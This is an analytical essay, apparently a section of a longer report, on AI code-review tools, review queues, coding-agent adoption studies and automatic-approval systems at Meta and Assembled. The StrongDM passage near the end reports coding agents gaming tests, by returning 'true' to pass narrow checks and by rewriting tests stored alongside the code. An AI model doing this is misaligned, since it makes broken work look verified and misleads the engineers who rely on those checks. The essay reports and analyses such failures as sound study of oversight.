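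These reviewers rewrote the code themselves. A second model is less risky when it only adds findings for someone to check, because a person can ignore a bad comment. Not putting the findings to a vote also helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A code reviewer can often run the program to confirm a finding that only one model reported.

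### Tests, and a human reading first

Running code can expose an error that both models share. A test that creates a symbolic link inside `/safedir` pointing outside it will show that the path check is unsafe, even if both models are wrong about `abspath`. But someone has to think of testing such a link, and a model that writes the code, the review and the tests may overlook it in all three.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how often AI reviewers accept wrong code that has passed tests. They collected changes that AI agents had made to Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the changes and could write and run tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at its low effort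 setting and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate of any model and setting.

That probably overstates the gap, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may check something the original bug report did not require. Still, passing tests and a clean AI review together are weaker evidence that a change is correct than they might seem, because the bugs that tests miss are often hard for the AI reviewer to find too.

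Reviewers can address both problems by reading the change before they see the tool's comments. If the tool then reports no errors, they have already finished their own search. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on other AI-assisted decisions in which people relied less on the AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order for code review but did not test it.

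Human reviewers also notice different things from AI reviewers. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of the 139 cases where people and AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. Human reviewers often commented on what was missing, while AI reviewers paid more attention to formatting. Instruction files aren't code, and no test can show whether a rule belongs in one, but code reviewers make similar judgements when they ask whether a change solves the right problem.

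The drawback is that an unaided first reading saves the reviewer no time. A reviewer could instead spend a few minutes noting where the change is most likely to fail before opening the tool's comments, though this might preserve only part of the independent search. The tool can still help the author in the meantime. Meta already shows AI-proposed fixes to authors while keeping them collapsed for reviewers, and a review tool could do the same with its comments until the reviewer has finished a first reading.

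## Whether review keeps pace as code volume grows

Reading a change before opening the tool's comments helps reviewers look for problems independently, but it takes time, and teams that use coding agents have more changes to read. Whether reviewers keep up depends on how much time the tool saves on each change and how fast the number of changes grows. A small saving per change can make the review queue much shorter, but growth in the number of changes can soon cancel that gain.

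### A simple model of the queue

If a tool removes a share *f* of the time a review takes, review capacity grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*). Removing a quarter of the time raises capacity by at most a third, and doubling capacity requires removing half. The real gain is smaller because people also spend time checking the tool's comments.

A hypothetical team that has 15 hours a week for review and spends 30 minutes on each change can review 30 changes a week. A tool that saves 8 minutes per change would by itself raise that to about 41. But checking the tool's comments adds 4.5 minutes, so each review takes 26.5 minutes. The team can then review about 34 changes a week, about 1.13 times as many as before, provided that reviewers still catch as many bugs.

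A standard formula from queueing theory gives the effect on waiting:

average time in the queue = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both in changes per week. The answer is in weeks and includes the review itself.

| Changes arriving per week | Average time without the tool | Average time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 weeks | 0.07 weeks |
| 27 | 0.33 weeks | 0.14 weeks |
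| 33.75 | the queue never stops growing | 4.7 weeks |

At 20 changes a week, the unaided team finishes with each one half a working day after it arrives. At 27 a week, only 35% more, the delay is more than a day and a half. The tool adds just 13% to the team's capacity, but it cuts that longer delay by more than half because the team was close to its limit.

The relief ends once about 31 changes arrive each week, when the assisted team's wait returns to 0.33 weeks. At 33.75 changes a week, a quarter more than 27, the team is nearly at capacity and a change waits about a month.

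The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are very long, that the whole team works like one fast reviewer, and that nobody withdraws a change because of the wait. Arrivals must also stay below capacity long enough for the queue to settle. Real teams break all of these assumptions to some extent, so the exact delays the formula predicts matter less than how steeply they rise as arrivals approach capacity.

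In the example, every change is also equally hard to review. Suppose instead that changes get bigger and each takes 36 minutes to review. The unaided team can handle only 25 a week, so if 27 arrive, its backlog grows by two a week. With the same savings and checking time as before, the assisted team can handle 27.7, so it barely keeps up, and each change takes nearly a week and a half to get through review.

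### Faster reviews, longer queues

Developers describe a situation much like the assisted team's. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Only 4% and 11% said the opposite. Yet 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring arrived, while 22% said it had become easier.

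The paper, from November 2026, does not name the company. Its first author did the work as an intern at Microsoft, where the other three authors work. For the 24 interviews, the researchers mostly approached the people who had commented on the most pull requests in two large repositories. They then emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 gave usable answers, a response rate of 9%. People who found review frustrating may have been more willing to reply.

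The researchers tested whether AI review helps with volume using four measures: whether people had used AI for review, whether they had seen AI comments on changes they were reviewing, and how often each happened. None was associated with less difficulty keeping up, or with any change in difficulty since AI-assisted authoring began. The link between using AI for review and greater difficulty, mentioned in the first section, was weak (a correlation of 0.16).

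A tool's users can report more difficulty than non-users even if the tool helps them. Suppose teams rate their difficulty with review from 1 to 5. A team with few reviews rates it 2 and doesn't adopt a tool. An overloaded team rates it 4.5, adopts a tool and improves to 4. A later survey would record 4 for the team with the tool and 2 for the team without it.

Heavy review load does seem to lead people to adopt AI review tools, as it did with the interviewee from the first section who built a review agent. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely writes that AI review tools boomed as engineering leaders worried about the growing load.

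Asking people how their difficulty has changed doesn't fully solve the problem, because the adopters' load may also have grown faster. The survey had few non-users to compare them with. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for review and only 1% had no experience of it.

Growing code volume may be another reason why reviews can get faster without the queue getting shorter. In the model, the assisted team handles 33.75 arrivals a week and finishes each review 12% faster than it did without the tool at 20 arrivals a week, but its queue is far longer. Its members could truthfully report both faster reviews and more trouble keeping up.

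Authors may also submit more pull requests when review gets faster. One interviewee said they could produce five a day, but that dealing with feedback and builds "holds me back." If review became easier, this person would presumably open more. The formula treats the rate of new pull requests as fixed, so it would overstate how much a tool shortens the wait in such a team, though the team might still get more done.

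The survey also asked reviewers what made their work hard. The five challenges that people most often met at least half the time were:

| Challenge | Met at least half the time | More common since AI-assisted authoring | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
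| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 34% | 42% | 25% |

Size comes first, and review tools also do worst on large changes. In the benchmark of commercial tools described earlier, the tools missed a much larger share of the problems in changes of over 1,000 lines. Many reviewers also don't feel able to leave the reading to these tools. Of those asked about AI review, 54% said that the comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

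Fifty-six percent of respondents felt more mentally drained by review than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. The model leaves out these effects. Fifteen hours of review may be less careful in a week with 34 changes than in a week with 20.

Among respondents, 47% said that pull request descriptions lacking needed context had become less common, while 20% said they had become more common. Respondents also tended to say that the same kinds of mistake recurred less often across pull requests. The interviewees, who had heavier review loads, reported the reverse on both points. Some of them suggested that AI may have increased the number of pull requests that have a description at all, but said that AI-written descriptions often leave out why the change was made.

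### What happened when firms adopted coding agents

Records of people's work avoid some of the problems with surveys. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover code, task lists and calendars, and include when each firm adopted AI coding tools.

Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, compared how firms changed after adopting coding agents with how other firms changed over the same period. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and another in September. By August, pull requests have risen by 50% at the first firm and 15% at the second. The second firm's growth is roughly what the first would have had without agents, so the estimated effect of the agents is about 35 percentage points. The study combines many such comparisons using a method called staggered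 difference-in-differences.

This method works only if the firms would have followed similar paths without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because the timing of adoption depended partly on how long each firm took over security checks, legal approval and small pilots. The assumption would fail if firms tended to adopt agents just before a big push to release software. The method also can't separate the effects of the agents from those of anything else firms typically introduced at the same time, such as a review tool.

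The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. The version of 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms up to March and finds that agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the results of the 14 November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August:

| After adopting coding agents | Change |
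|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues (completed tasks) | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Coding labour | −22.7% |
| Review labour | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The larger effect on pull requests could mean that agents had improved by the summer, or that the estimate depends on which firms and months are in the data. Either way, review did not keep pace in these firms. Pull requests took more than 50% longer to get approved, even though the firms had moved a good deal of labour into review.

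By these figures, labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06), so most of the additional reviewing went to the additional pull requests. To handle 35.7% more pull requests without more reviewing hours, a tool would have had to cut the time per review by about 26%, after counting the time people spent on its comments, whereas the tool in the model cuts it by 12%.

In the November version of the study, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. The tools evidently did not prevent the delays. The study estimates the effect of adopting coding agents but has no separate estimate for review tools, so the tools may still have shortened the delays.

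More encouragingly, bug reports in these firms had not risen, and reviews had become slower and drawn more comments. Two days before writing about the paper, Woodruff had published an essay arguing that most teams respond to a surge of code by approving it without reading it properly. The paper changed his mind, and he now sees review as a safeguard that works under heavy load.

Woodruff also thinks pull requests rose more than completed tasks (35.7% versus 13.7%) because reviewers caught problems and sent work back. The August version of the paper gives this some support, since a larger share of changes needed revision after adoption. But the gap could also arise if agents split each task into more pull requests, or if people used agents for cleanup that wasn't listed as a task. Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no evidence that tasks had grown.

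Bug reports are also a limited measure of quality. Woodruff points out that they provide little information about outages, on which the paper has no data, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval.

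Other firms have responded by reviewing less of their code. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Review load grew along with output, and people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes.

Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. In the Harvard data, 82.8% of reviews came from somebody who already knew the code. A large firm therefore has many small queues, each depending on the few people who understand one part of the system. One queue can become overloaded while reviewers elsewhere have time to spare, which the formula for a single queue does not account for.

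Chen and Stratton also simulated software output up to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to about 2.8 times its level in the first case. The second case assumes an improvement in review that nobody has yet demonstrated, so the results are better read as an estimate of the value of faster review than as a forecast.

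Woodruff worries about how firms will react to that second figure. A firm can shorten approval times by making changes easier to understand or by approving more of them without reading them, and a chart of those times would look the same in both cases.

### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found an even larger gap between writing software and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), they followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but only 30% more releases.

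| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to no tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers who adopt AI tools may already be unusually active, and people who seem not to have adopted them may be using them privately. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had similar activity over the previous 12 weeks and on the day of adoption. The matched groups showed no sign of diverging before adoption, and the researchers also tested the method on coding tools that don't use AI.

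Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks in later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. It measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

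A small calculation shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let *A* be the amount of code reaching a stage and *H* the human effort there, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made only for this example, the standard formula for the stage's output is

output = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. When code is that plentiful, output grows in proportion to *H*, so even a modest improvement in reviewers' effectiveness is valuable. A tool that made them 13% more effective would raise output by 13%.

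But the study did not measure review time, and its figures don't show that review is the bottleneck. The largest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.5 times as many pull requests, comes before a reviewer would normally be involved. Some of it may be because people now use more lines of code for the same purpose. The later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, covers review, but also testing and decisions about what to release and when. Somebody working alone on a public project may have no reviewer. Releases may also contain more changes than they used to, in which case the number of releases would understate how much people shipped.

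Reviewers may not be the last bottleneck either, because faster review would let developers release more software without creating more demand for it. The researchers found more new apps overall across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* asks whether the shrinking gains reflect a fundamental limit or organisations that haven't adapted yet. The data can't show which. Demirer and colleagues expect the answer to depend partly on whether future models write code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages.

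### Larger changes at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that lines of code per change that a person merged at Meta grew by 105.9% over one year. The number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%, and the researchers attribute more than 80% of that increase to coding agents.

If the two figures cover roughly the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, though the paper doesn't say by how much. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for review.

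Under the multiplier formula, a tool would have to cut the time per review by about 34% to offset the growth in the number of changes alone. If reading time also grew in proportion to the number of lines, the tool would have to cut it by about 68%. The required cut is probably somewhere in between, because some review work, such as finding out what a change is for, doesn't double when the amount of code does.

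Adams and colleagues conclude that having people read most code changes does not scale. Meta has responded by letting some low-risk changes through without human review, so it is trying to reduce the number of changes people must review as well as the time each review takes.

### Reports of faster throughput

Not all the evidence points to a growing backlog. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the Harvard data, switched on Cursor's Bugbot for 18 of its own engineers and reports that their pull-request throughput more than doubled. It says this was a designed experiment that accounted for the fact that productive developers tend to adopt tools early.

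The company said its engineers had not written more code but "started shipping it differently," which probably means they split their work into smaller pull requests. An engineer who submits a 200-line change as two 100-line changes doubles their measured throughput without writing more code. Smaller changes may still help, since they are easier to read and review tools miss less in them. But a multiplier based on the number of changes has to compare changes of similar size, or splitting them will look like added capacity.

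Jellyfish has also reported shorter delivery times in a much larger dataset of 20 million pull requests from about 1,000 companies, summarised in ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025). Companies with full AI adoption had roughly twice the pull-request throughput, and cycle times fell by 24%, although pull requests were 18% larger.

This and the Harvard finding that approval takes 56.1% longer can both be true, because cycle time usually runs from the first commit to the merge and so includes much of the time spent writing code. Suppose a change used to take 40 hours to write and 20 to get approved. If agents halve the writing time and approval takes 56% longer, the total falls from 60 hours to about 51, even though approval now takes about 31 hours.

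The Jellyfish analysis is also older, with data starting in June 2024, when many firms had only AI assistants that suggest code. In their August version, Chen and Stratton find that such assistants raised the number of pull requests by just 5%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and they attribute the review bottleneck to agents. A team well below its review capacity can absorb 5% more changes without much trouble.

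Other industry figures look worse for review than the Harvard ones. NetForemost's *The Bottleneck Didn't Disappear, It Just Changed Its Address* cites data from Faros, another engineering-analytics company, on 22,000 developers. Under high AI adoption, the median review time rose by 441%, and the number of pull requests merged without any human review rose by 31%. If the increase in unreviewed merges holds more widely, Woodruff's revised view of how firms respond is too optimistic.

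The Faros estimate is about eight times the Harvard one. Teams with high adoption may differ from other teams in many ways, and a simple comparison would attribute the whole difference to AI. Chen and Stratton's method controls for differences between firms that stay constant over time, so their smaller figure is probably the better guide to how agents affect a typical firm in their data.

Backlogs can also build up at stages other than review. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports figures from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams. Across 28 million workflows, throughput rose by 59%, but throughput on the main version of the code fell by 7% for the median team. The success rate of builds fell to 70.8%, a five-year low. Some of the changes that didn't reach the main version may therefore have failed automated checks, and a tool that sped up human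 review would not have got them merged.

### What a causal test would need

The studies above mostly estimate what happens when people write more code with AI. To learn whether a review tool increases review capacity, researchers would have to vary the review tool while everyone kept the same coding tools. They could switch it on for randomly chosen teams several months before the others.

Randomising whole teams is better than randomising individual changes, because changes in the same team compete for the same reviewers. If a tool saves ten minutes on one change, the reviewer can start the next one earlier, even if the tool wasn't used on that one. An experiment that compared the two changes would miss part of the benefit. Some teams would also need to be close to the limit of what they can review, because in a team with time to spare, a useful tool might free up hours without leading to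 any more reviews.

Researchers would need to record how many minutes people spend on review, including time spent on the tool's comments. Time to approval is a poor substitute because most of it is waiting. They would also need to record the number and size of the changes developers submit, since a tool could lead developers to split their work into smaller changes or to submit more of it.

Effects on quality take the most data to detect. Suppose that 2% of merged changes contain a serious bug, and that the researchers want to notice if a tool raises this to 2.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 14,000 changes in each group. A team that merges 27 changes a week would take about ten years to produce that many, so a year-long experiment would need at least ten such teams in each group, and probably more, because changes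 from the same team tend to resemble one another.

Planting bugs would make the test easier to run. If reviewers normally catch 60% of planted bugs, about 400 in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 50%. The researchers would have to remove any bugs the reviewers missed before the code reached users, and planted bugs can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A large company could use planted bugs to get an early answer and also follow merged changes for months to see which ones needed repair.

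Earlier trials only partly tested whether review keeps pace as code volume grows. Those at Meta and TATA 1mg timed real reviews but did not establish how many bugs reviewers caught. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues measured both review time and bugs caught, but it had no queue of waiting changes.

The test would also have to run for longer than a few weeks. Reviewers need time to learn which comments to trust, and the study of 400 repeat reviewers in the previous section suggests that they may also become less careful as they get used to approving AI-written code. A one-month trial could record the time saved but end before the missed bugs were found.

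## How organisations decide which changes people still read

Many companies with growing queues have not waited for a test like that and now use AI to choose which changes people read, as well as to help people read them. Skipping changes can raise capacity far more than reading them faster. In the previous section's model, the tool made each review 12% shorter, which let the team handle 13% more changes. If the team instead stopped reading changes that take up half its review time, it could handle twice as many.

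The changes that people skip will usually be the short and simple ones, so a team may have to skip far more than half of its changes to save half of its review time. The extra capacity counts toward the multiplier only if no more bugs get through than when people read every change.

### Authors check their own changes first

The option that removes the least human reading is to have authors check their changes, by hand or with a tool, before they ask for review. Newman and colleagues gave developers a list of 14 strategies for coping with review and asked which they had used or seen used, and which two of those had helped most. These are the top five, and two others that affect what reviewers read:

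| Strategy | Used it or saw it used | Picked it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review a change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
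| Block changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Improve tools for deciding which changes need review first | 17% | 8% |

Review before submission narrowly came first. Fewer people had experience of the runner-up, but about 72% of those who did picked it, compared with 66% for review before submission. In a separate list of strategies for AI review, having authors run the tool first also ranked highest, with an estimated 29% chance that a respondent would rank it first. Running several passes or several agents was second, at 20%. These rankings reflect developers' opinions, and the researchers did not measure whether any strategy saved time or caught more bugs.

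One engineering manager asks everyone on the team to run a review agent before opening a pull request, then checks whether they did by asking the AI the same question. Another interviewee wanted the step to be mandatory: "you must carefully review your own code before you're asking my time."

Having authors run an AI review before they request a human one saves reviewers from reading code that is about to change, though they still have to read the final version. Newman and colleagues recommend the practice but caution that authors and reviewers see a change differently, so an author's AI review may not free the reviewer to think about design.

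Running a tool also doesn't prove that the author understands the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents were willing to spend time on one if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond passing automated checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. An author who forwards the tool's comments to a coding agent and submits the result may meet none of these conditions.

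### Ranking changes by risk

Reviewers can also read some changes, or some parts of a change, more carefully than others. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% said they had become more selective about what they looked at within a pull request, and 36% assessed a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it. Fewer used AI to set these priorities, with a quarter using it to prioritise changes within a pull request and 13% to choose between pull requests.

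Reviewers used to judge risk partly by who wrote the code. One interviewee said this no longer works because reviewers can't tell how closely an author has engaged with AI-written code, so every change needs checking "as if an intern has written the code."

Meta instead uses a machine-learning model called Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a problem such as a production incident (a failure in a live service). In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes.

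Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, and the model flags 100 changes, including 6 of the harmful ones. About one in 17 flagged changes is then harmful, compared with one in 225 of the rest, so it makes sense to read the flagged changes first. If people still read the others later, the only effects of a wrong score are some delay and perhaps less attention.

Organisations can also use AI reviewers' weaknesses to decide which changes people should read. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that agents were less effective on larger and more varied changes, and on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. It recommends putting more human and automated effort into complex changes.

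### Automatic approval at Meta

Meta merges some low-risk changes without human review. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), has different rules for different authors.

A change written by an AI agent has to pass three checks to merge without human review. Fixed rules first exclude open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law, and agents that Meta has not approved for the system. The change must then have a low enough risk score, normally among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for agent tasks with a good record. Finally, a language model must place every part of the code in a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A person reviews the change if there is any sign of risk. Approved changes merge after a delay, during which someone can still reject them.

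Meta also tracks the sets of instructions it gives its agents. Before a set's changes can merge automatically, the set must have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected its changes. Each set also has a daily limit on automatic merges. When an ordinary program makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, people approve the program once, and its individual changes skip both human and AI review.

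By default, Meta lets a person merge a code change immediately if it ranks among the safest 5%, and a colleague reads it afterwards. A change that passes a stricter check may not need that later reading. Meta trusts some agents more than its engineers because those agents do narrow, repetitive tasks and have a record that Meta can check.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. This is good evidence that RADAR selects safe changes, but much weaker evidence that skipping human review did no harm, because the selected changes would have been safer anyway. In the example with 1,000 changes, the unflagged group has less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's incident rate before anyone reviews either group.

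Domain experts examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is reassuring, though it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed. Sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results would be a stronger test.

The time savings are also uncertain. Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The median time waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower, but again the two groups contained different kinds of change.

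### Automatic approval at Assembled

*Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Assembled, which sells customer-support software. After its engineers adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. The company first tried automatically approving changes that affected only tests, but too few changes qualified to make a difference.

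OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now review each change separately. A third agent reads both reviews and decides whether the change meets the company's policy. The change must have a good description, direct evidence that it works, and fewer than 1,000 changed lines. It must also follow existing patterns in the code and avoid sensitive areas such as authentication, billing and permissions. A review takes a median of eight minutes and costs about $3.57.

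Within three weeks of the full launch, the system was approving 43% of merged changes. The number of merged pull requests reached 2.4 times its level before the company adopted coding agents. If both figures describe the same period, people were approving about 1.4 times as many changes as they did before the agents (0.57 × 2.4).

Merges of changes with at least 600 lines rose to 3.5 times their earlier level, although the system generally didn't approve these. Wang thinks reviewers could concentrate better on large changes once the small ones had left their queue. Reported bugs fell by 27%, and the share of changes that developers reverted stayed at 0.8%. Wang acknowledges that the period was too short to draw conclusions about quality and that the system may not have caused the whole increase in merges.

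The policy also changed what engineers submitted. They added screenshots and test evidence, and split large changes into pieces that were more likely to qualify. This made the changes easier to review, but engineers could also learn to satisfy the policy without making their code safer. Wang warns that a loose policy attracts work because nobody looks at it closely. A policy that is too strict also fails, because engineers stop using it after a few rejections. At first, the team that owned the policy read every change itself, compared its decisions with the system's, and found that the original rules were too strict.

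### When the risk score is wrong

Suppose an agent submits the path check from the first section, which lets users follow symbolic links out of a safe directory. The change is short, passes its tests and is in `utils.py`, so a risk model wrongly ranks it among the safest 20%.

If the team uses the score only to order its queue, somebody still reads the change eventually, but if it uses the score to approve changes, nobody does. Suppose the team also saves money by giving changes scored as low-risk only a brief AI review, which misses the link. Because the score was wrong, the change gets neither a human reviewer nor the fuller AI review that might have flagged the link. The team counts the change as a successful automatic approval until someone uses the link to read a private file.

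The earlier example with 1,000 changes shows how much depends on the other checks. Suppose that people catch half of the harmful changes they read:

| Arrangement | Changes that people read | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| People read only flagged changes | 100 | 3 | 7 |
| The same, and an AI reviewer catches half of the harmful unflagged changes | 100 | 5 | 5 |
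| The same, but the AI reviewer catches none of them | 100 | 3 | 7 |

With a good second check, the team reads 90% fewer changes without merging more harmful ones. But if the same features cause errors in both the AI reviewer and the risk model, the second check adds nothing. Meta's checks should overlap less, since its fixed rules use information such as file paths while its language model analyses the code.

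Teams can look for such failures by having people read a random sample of automatically approved changes. But someone who read 45 of the 900 unflagged changes would have less than a one in five chance of finding any of the four harmful ones, even if they recognised every harmful change they read. Random checks are better for discovering that a policy lets many bad changes through than for catching any particular one.

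### When people stop reading without a rule

Human review can also decline gradually, without a policy on which changes are safe to skip. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes this at a mid-sized company that aimed to double its merged pull requests per engineer. As AI review spread there, the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

The fall in human review came almost entirely from reviews in which a person wrote a comment, which dropped from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half. People still reviewed more than two thirds of the changes, so Newman and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as AI review largely replacing human review.

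People seem to have written more reviews in total than before. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests, so 21% of the new total is about 1.7 times as many as 39% of the old one. But it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and each handled about twice as many changes. The median reviewer commented on about as many changes as before and approved about twice as many without comment.

Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. By then, the slowest pull requests were closing faster, mostly because more changes bypassed careful human review. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to close, up from about 63 before the surge. The share of changes that reverted earlier work did not rise, but this measure misses many bugs and is a weak indicator of how easy the code will be to maintain.

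In public projects, most changes written by agents have no visible human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61%. Of the 12,975 that were reviewed, 59% were reviewed only by agents, 10% only by people, and 31% by both. (The paper's text gives 40% for the last group, but its counts give 31%.) Overall, about 16% of the pull requests showed any human participation in review.

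People may have read many of the others without leaving a comment. The figures also don't show that people neglect changes because an agent wrote them. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was nearly the same:

| Recorded reviewers | Agent-written pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
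| Agents and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Counting human comments on agent-written changes could therefore overstate how much people evaluated the code.

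### Whether people should have to review code

Some teams have given up human code review on principle. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team at the security company StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Willison (2026), a software developer who saw a demonstration, compares this to a "dark factory", a plant whose robots can work with the lights off. According to StrongDM, people concentrate on specifying what the software should do and correcting the system that builds it.

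Some organisations require human review of every pull request. Newman and colleagues report this rule in guidelines from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux operating system. Defra, the UK's environment department, calls human review of AI-generated code "essential" in its guidance and asks for a second reviewer on security-critical code. Many open-source projects have taken a similar position. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 AI policies among GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

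The two sides disagree partly about what testing can establish. StrongDM's team does not trust ordinary tests either. McCarthy recalls that an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned `true`, and that agents could rewrite tests stored alongside the code. The team therefore describes whole tasks a user should be able to complete, and often stores these scenarios outside the codebase. A language model helps judge how many attempts at these tasks would satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs to run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

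A scenario with a symbolic link would expose the faulty path check more reliably than most human readers would. But someone has to think to include the link, and the model that grades the result has to mark it as a failure. People who want mandatory review expect a reader to notice some of what the scenarios leave out. McCarthy gives no figures for bugs or incidents, so outsiders can't tell how often StrongDM's scenarios miss something important.

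*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* has some evidence for both views. It tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to public projects, each with a known bug. The best AI reviewer's top five comments caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. A team that replaced its human reviewers with this AI reviewer would miss about a fifth of the bugs they used to catch, but would find nearly two thirds of those they used to miss.

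By these figures, the agent alone would find more bugs than people alone if people miss at least one bug for every three they catch, which seems likely. Keeping both would find the most. The agents did considerably worse on a company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the project. But the best overall score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months, so at least for ordinary changes, the case for human review may weaken quickly if it relies only on finding bugs.

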